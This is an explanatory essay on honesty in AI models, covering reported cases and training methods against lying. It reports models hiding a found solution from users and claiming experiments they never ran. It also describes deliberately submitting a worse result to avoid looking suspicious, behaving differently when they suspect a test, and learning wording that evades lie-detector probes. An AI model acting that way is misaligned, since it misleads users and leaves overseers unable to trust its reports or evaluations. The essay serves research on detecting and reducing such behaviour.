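A model that writes code or runs experiments also reports what it has done. Nobody tells it to misreport, but the user wants a working result, and admitting a shortcut or failure may look worse than hiding it.

Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the solution had been left somewhere in the files, for example in a newer version of the software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user. Opus 5 did so more often, although it had resisted pressure on MASK better than Mythos 5.1. The sample was small, so the ranking is uncertain. MASK could not have detected these omissions, because it counts only explicit falsehoods.

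Some reports are plainly false. In a chat where it could not run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, then reported that one strategy won decisively "in my runs". Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes such activity in words. When the model made this claim, the descriptions included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This is unusually direct evidence that a model recognised a fabrication while writing it, although the tool's descriptions may be wrong. The researchers mostly examined transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged, so the case does not show how common such behaviour is.

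In another case, Mythos Preview had to train a model and submit predictions. It used administrator access to find the correct answers, which let it reduce its error almost to zero, but it submitted a version with a larger error because a perfect result would "look suspicious". Anthropic found this one case in a sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, after a grader model picked out 20 for people to review.

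False reports can also mislead the people who check for them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 in which automatic graders accused the model of cheating. peralice at first suspected that the graders were wrong, because the model's explanations looked sound. Closer inspection showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code in ways that materially changed what the solution did.

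Claude models have improved on simpler failures. Earlier ones often made up the output of a tool they didn't have, as if they had run a command or queried a database. Mythos Preview consistently said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

### Is a requested falsehood a lie?

A model that says something false to follow a system prompt may be playing a role, like an actor on stage, rather than lying. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Their program checks only for the contradiction. They rely on their choice of situations to establish the intention, excluding obvious fiction and silly requests such as saying that the moon is made of cheese.

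They also tested whether a model would admit to lying. After GPT-4o had answered a pressure prompt, they sent a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict on whether it had lied in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the model's statements differed from its beliefs. It is weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive, because a model that was only playing a role could also admit afterward that its statements were false.

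In practice, it matters more whether the person receiving the statement knows it isn't a sincere answer. Someone who asks for an article claiming the moon landing was faked isn't deceived by getting one, though later readers might be. Writing it is closer to helping the user mislead the public than to lying to the user. About a third of the private examples are requests for disinformation or for more of a misleading draft, and the role-play objection is somewhat persuasive for those. It is much weaker when an assistant has facts about a product and gives the customer a false account of them. The customer can't see the script, and a human salesperson who followed it would be deceiving them too.

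Ren and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, no single kind of situation accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies on MASK. If role-play explained most of the lying, the lies should have been concentrated among the requests for drafts and disinformation. The role-play objection applies better to the decline in Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic's examples of that decline are mainly conspiracy theories that an operator had requested. A score for each kind of situation would show how much of the decline affects users who are themselves misled.

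### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Ren and colleagues tried to keep models from recognising their tests by avoiding prompts written by language models and stock names such as "John Doe" or "ABC Company", which can make a scenario look artificial. This is harder with newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge found that in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, it internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card includes little information on whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

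Some experiments have measured the effect by changing what the model is told. In peralice's test, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). The work took a couple of days and the author calls it very tentative. It also measured cheating rather than lying. But it suggests that a new version of a model can be more sensitive to being tested than the previous one.

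Researchers can also intervene inside the network to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic inhibited one internal direction associated with being tested, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

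The effect can also make a model look worse. In its analysis of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model internally treated a scenario as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. A model that considers a request for disinformation unreal might likewise write it because nobody would be misled, in which case MASK would overstate the model's dishonesty.

How far suspicion could distort a score depends mainly on how common it is. Let s be the share of prompts on which a model suspects a test, v its lying rate on those, and u its lying rate on the rest. The measured rate is

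s × v + (1 − s) × u.

If a model's measured lying rate is 5%, the worst case is that it never lies when it suspects a test. In that case, if it suspects a test on 43% of the prompts, it lies on about 9% of the rest. If it suspects one on 90%, it lies on half of the rest. Published MASK scores don't come with an estimate of s, the share of prompts on which the model suspects a test, and an estimate from a general audit may be too high or too low for these prompts.

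## Can training be changed so that truth wins?

Developers can train a model to guess less and to stick to its answers under pressure, but only where someone can check the answers or establish what the model believes. Some methods change the reward so that "I don't know" scores better than a mistake. Others fine-tune the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would to a neutral question, or reward it for reporting afterwards what it did wrong.

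### Why guessing pays

Some false answers arise before fine-tuning, even if the training text contains no errors. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed this by comparing writing with classifying. A model that gives true statements higher probabilities than false ones can also sort true statements from false ones. Where no classifier could sort them, the model must therefore write errors too. For a calibrated base model and facts with many plausible wrong answers, the bound is roughly

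share of errors written ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified.

Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A tuned model could avoid these errors by abstaining, but often it doesn't. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. On most tests, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a mistake and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

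Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The one that abstains when unsure scores 60. The one that guesses scores 68 on average, so it looks better on a leaderboard even though it makes about 32 mistakes.

Subtracting a point for each mistake reverses the order, to 60 against 36. With +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake, the average score for answering is

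p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only if p is above 50%. To set a different threshold t, a test can subtract t/(1 − t) points per mistake, since

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0 exactly when p > t.

A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in their instructions. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model does best under a heavy penalty and a bold one under a light penalty, so no imperfect model does best under every penalty.

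The argument is about tests, which influence training because developers try to improve their models' scores. The same arithmetic applies directly to the reward in reinforcement learning.

### A reward for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model writes two answers to a question, one wrong and one "I don't know". A binary reward gives both −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-level reward, the scores are −1 and 0, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 and the abstention +1. If the other answer had been correct, the abstention would have had an advantage of −1. The model learns to abstain on questions where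 its attempts usually fail.

The team trained models on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B, which could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| SFT | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | −17.8 |
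| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-level reward lowered the rate of wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 61%. It also raised the truthfulness score (last column) by 21.1 points. A relative change in that score would mean little, because the score can be negative.

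The model also gave fewer correct answers, losing about one for every 3.7 mistakes it avoided. That is worthwhile if a mistake does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the models trained with SFT or the binary reward were wrong nearly every time.

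A developer can adjust the model's caution by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when 2p − 1 > a, so the threshold for p is (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, these rewards produced abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%, and wrong-answer rates of 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%.

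The results depended heavily on the grader. Wei and colleagues used a language model to compare each answer with the known one. When they replaced this grader with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on nearly every question, answering 3.6% incorrectly and almost none correctly. The rule presumably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so answering had a lower expected reward than abstaining.

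Training on factual questions also helped a little with school mathematics. The share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and the share answered wrongly fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. A model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it had always failed abstained on 91.3% of the same problems. It had apparently learned to abstain on unfamiliar kinds of question, even when it could solve them.

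### Other ways to train for uncertainty

Researchers first taught models to abstain mainly through demonstrations. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 Chat 13B answer 8,000 trivia questions ten times each. In their most effective method, they fine-tuned the model on all ten answers, replacing each wrong one with "I don't know". If the model had answered a question correctly nine times, the question appeared in the training data nine times with the right answer and once with "I don't know".

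After training, the model abstained on 67.7% of the questions it could not answer before and still could not, and on 15.9% of those it had previously answered correctly. Its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%. The team's honesty score averages the abstention rate on the first group with the share of the second group on which the model did not abstain. The score rose from 50, which is what a model that never abstains would get, to 75.9.

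This score measures whether a model admits ignorance. Yang and colleagues assumed that a model rarely gives a wrong answer when it knows the right one, unless someone has prompted or trained it to. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, also from 2023, assistants dropped correct answers after mild objections from users, which contradicts this assumption.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tried to make the reward reflect what the model knows. They had a model answer each training question six times, and recorded whether any answer was right and whether all six had the same meaning. These two results define four knowledge states, which the prompt then describes in words. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a value for the state:

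| | All answers agree | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | +2 | +1 |
| None is right | −1 | −2 |

With Llama 3 8B, most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The model correctly answered 61.5% of known questions after ordinary SFT and 72.3% after SFT with the knowledge states in the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised the share to 73.8%, and a final step that corrected answers with Wikipedia passages raised it to 74.3%.

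The design of the reward may explain why reinforcement learning added so little. Part of the reward is the value of the model's state, which is the same for every answer to a question. It therefore can't favour one answer over another, and it cancels in the formula for the ideal policy. The rest of the reward is for correctness, and it gives abstaining no more than a mistake. Telling the model how well it knew a subject seems to have helped more than rewarding it for its state.

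A third approach keeps the model answering but makes it state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains with

reward = k − (c − k)²,

where k is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this improved accuracy and calibration together. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is highest at c = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right about Canberra earns 0.49 on average by stating 70%, but only 0.40 by claiming certainty. However, Wei and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers.

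### Training a model to keep its answer

None of these rewards specifically trains a model to keep a correct answer when a user objects to it. For that, developers need training prompts that include such objections.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for such training methods. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one GPU and could not use answers from a stronger model. For comparison, the team asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas. The best human proposal against deception used consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a request that puts pressure on it as it would answer the same request without the pressure. The proposal has four steps.

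1. Ask the model science questions in several neutral ways, and keep those on which nearly all its answers agree with each other and with the known answer.
2. Write pressured versions, which push the model to deny the fact, build on a false premise or state the falsehood in writing. Keep mainly the versions that make it give way.
3. Give the model the plain request with a short instruction to be honest, and record its answer.
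4. Fine-tune it to give that same answer to the pressured request, without the instruction.

Training uses the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over the answer's tokens. The prompt is the pressured request, and the demonstration is the model's own honest answer. The honesty instruction helps produce that answer but is left out of the training prompt, so the model has to learn to behave as if it were there. Because the model wrote the answers itself, the method also avoids teaching it facts it doesn't know.

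The proposal avoids DPO, although pairs of honest and dishonest answers would be easy to make. It cites a 2024 experiment in which DPO on a small set of pairs was meant to increase refusals of harmful requests but lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely and a third answer more likely.

If training used only false pressure, a model could do well by contradicting every insistent user, including those who are right. About a quarter of the pressured prompts are therefore controls in which the pressure pushes toward the true answer. If a user offers a tip for hearing that Australia's capital is Canberra, the correct answer is still Canberra. Other controls contain true premises, which the model should accept without comment. With these controls, insistence is no clue to whether the user is right, so the model has to rely on what it knows.

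The best automated method extended this by pairing prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. The training set also included harmless formatting instructions that the model had to follow, so that it wouldn't learn to ignore all added text.

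### How far the improvement carries over

Chen and colleagues tested the deception methods on Gemma 2 2B, using three parts of MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its neutral answers. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. The automated method closed 82%, more than any human proposal. The researchers who wrote those proposals could not revise them after seeing results, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts.

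The improvement carried over to DeceptionBench, a test the agents never saw, and to a model 4.5 times larger. It was smaller in an audit where Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios and scored the model's worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The average deception score in three-turn conversations fell from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the possible improvement. A method from the middle of the agents' leaderboard scored 5.4, so further gains on MASK brought no measurable benefit in the audit.

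The training also appears to have made the model worse at following instructions in general. Its score on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The team's safeguard against lost capabilities allowed this drop because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Sycophancy was harder to reduce. The best method for Qwen 3.5 2B closed 26.4% of the gap, averaged across three tests using the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three results). It closed 67.7% on feedback about users' work and 33.3% on judgements of users' conduct, which implies about 8% on the third test, in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question.

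Supervised fine-tuning alone closed at most 6% of the gap on sycophancy, even when the agents could generate whatever training data they wanted. Adding a KL term that pulled the model toward a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. The best method also changed the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic before the model learned from it. Each figure comes from a single search, so the exact differences are uncertain.

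Experiments on larger models showed another trade-off. When the agents trained GLM-4 32B against ten kinds of failure at once, the best acceptable version closed 22.9% of the gap on deception and 16.7% of the gap on a combined measure of sycophancy and delusion. Another version closed 48.6% and 64.5% of those gaps, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often.

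They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a kind of training that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic on opinions. They also treat lying under pressure and obeying an instruction to lie as separate problems, and chose the unseen test to match lying under pressure. So their results don't show that the method would stop a model from following an operator's order to name Sydney.

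### Rewarding a separate confession

Another approach trains the model to report honestly on its main answer and leaves the answer itself alone. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, the confession, when a system message asks for one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about.

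A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. Suppose an answer that agrees with a mistaken user earns half a point more than one that corrects them. If a single reward covered both the answer and the confession, the model could lose that half point by admitting what it did. Separate rewards let it keep the half point and earn more for the admission. The model still has an incentive to agree with the user, so the main answer may be as false as before.

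In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required word count after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to alternate the lengths but failed.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, not of the failures. If the model had misbehaved in a quarter of cases, for example, it would have left about 18% of its failures unconfessed. OpenAI found that nearly all the unconfessed failures came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an error the model hadn't noticed.

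Confessions can therefore reveal dishonesty more easily than inaccuracy. A model that tells a user Australia's capital is Sydney can confess to the error only if it believes the capital is Canberra. The user may never see the confession, so it mainly helps developers who monitor or train the model. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not train confessions at large scale.

### When nobody can check the answer

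All these methods need something reliable to compare a statement with. The three-level reward needs the correct answer, consistency training needs researchers to be able to establish what the model believes, and a confession needs a judge that can recognise an honest account. The methods are hardest to apply where a model knows things that people can't verify.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, a system guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. The system's internal activity may register the theft, but a person who sees only the picture would conclude that the diamond is safe.

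The obvious way to train a model to tell the truth is to ask it many questions whose answers people can check, and reward correct answers. A model could earn that reward either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a well-informed person would conclude from the available evidence. If people judge every training case correctly, the two strategies give the same answers and have the same loss, so the training data can't favour either. They give different answers only in cases where people would be wrong. If the training set includes some of those cases, labelled with people's mistakes, predicting people has the lower loss. More examples of the same kind would increase that advantage.

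A reward could instead use a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The same problem then arises in training the probe, which also has to learn from examples with known answers. Jayabahu's probe, trained only on conversations in which the truth and the expected answer matched, failed completely when they differed.

Training a model against a probe that detects lies can teach it to evade the probe instead of telling the truth. Suppose a false answer earns 0.5 points more than a true one, and the model loses 1 point whenever the probe flags a lie. If the probe catches 90% of lies, lying lowers the model's average score by 0.4 points. If the model finds wording that the probe catches only 30% of the time, lying raises the average score by 0.2 points. Reinforcement learning will then favour that wording, and the probe will flag fewer lies, which will look as if the model has become more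 honest.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. The detector gave false statements a lie probability above 99.9%, even when they were in casual language, a foreign language or verse. But some technically false answers from models trained with GRPO used evasive wording or partial truths and scored much lower. The paper concludes that this kind of training is safest with a highly accurate detector and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model. Following that advice requires a developer to have an honest model already.

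Researchers also need realistic cases in which a model withholds something they can verify. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese open models that avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. The researchers know these facts, so they can tell whether a method has recovered them. Three leading models scored below 30% for honesty on questions about them. The paper's probes learn from pairs of conversations with the same assistant reply but different user messages, so they can't rely on differences in the reply's wording.

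Some evidence suggests that truthfulness spreads beyond the questions used in training. Yang and colleagues' model, trained on trivia, abstained on 86.2% of questions about scientific papers too recent for it to have seen. Wei and colleagues found improvements in mathematics, and Chen and colleagues found them in new scenarios. But in each case the original training signal was largely correct, and the researchers could check the new answers. These results show that a model can extend truthful behavior to a new subject, which is easier than learning to be more truthful than its graders.

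Results with weaker graders are mixed. Clymer and colleagues' reward models still favoured common misconceptions, and Wen and colleagues' imperfect rewards made models more convincing but hardly more correct.

OpenAI's confession experiments gave a more encouraging result. The team deliberately used a weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions during training, then checked both with a stronger model. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak judge in its main answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that would convince the judge. That advantage could shrink as models get better at inventing convincing accounts, or where the judge has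 no evidence to check them against.
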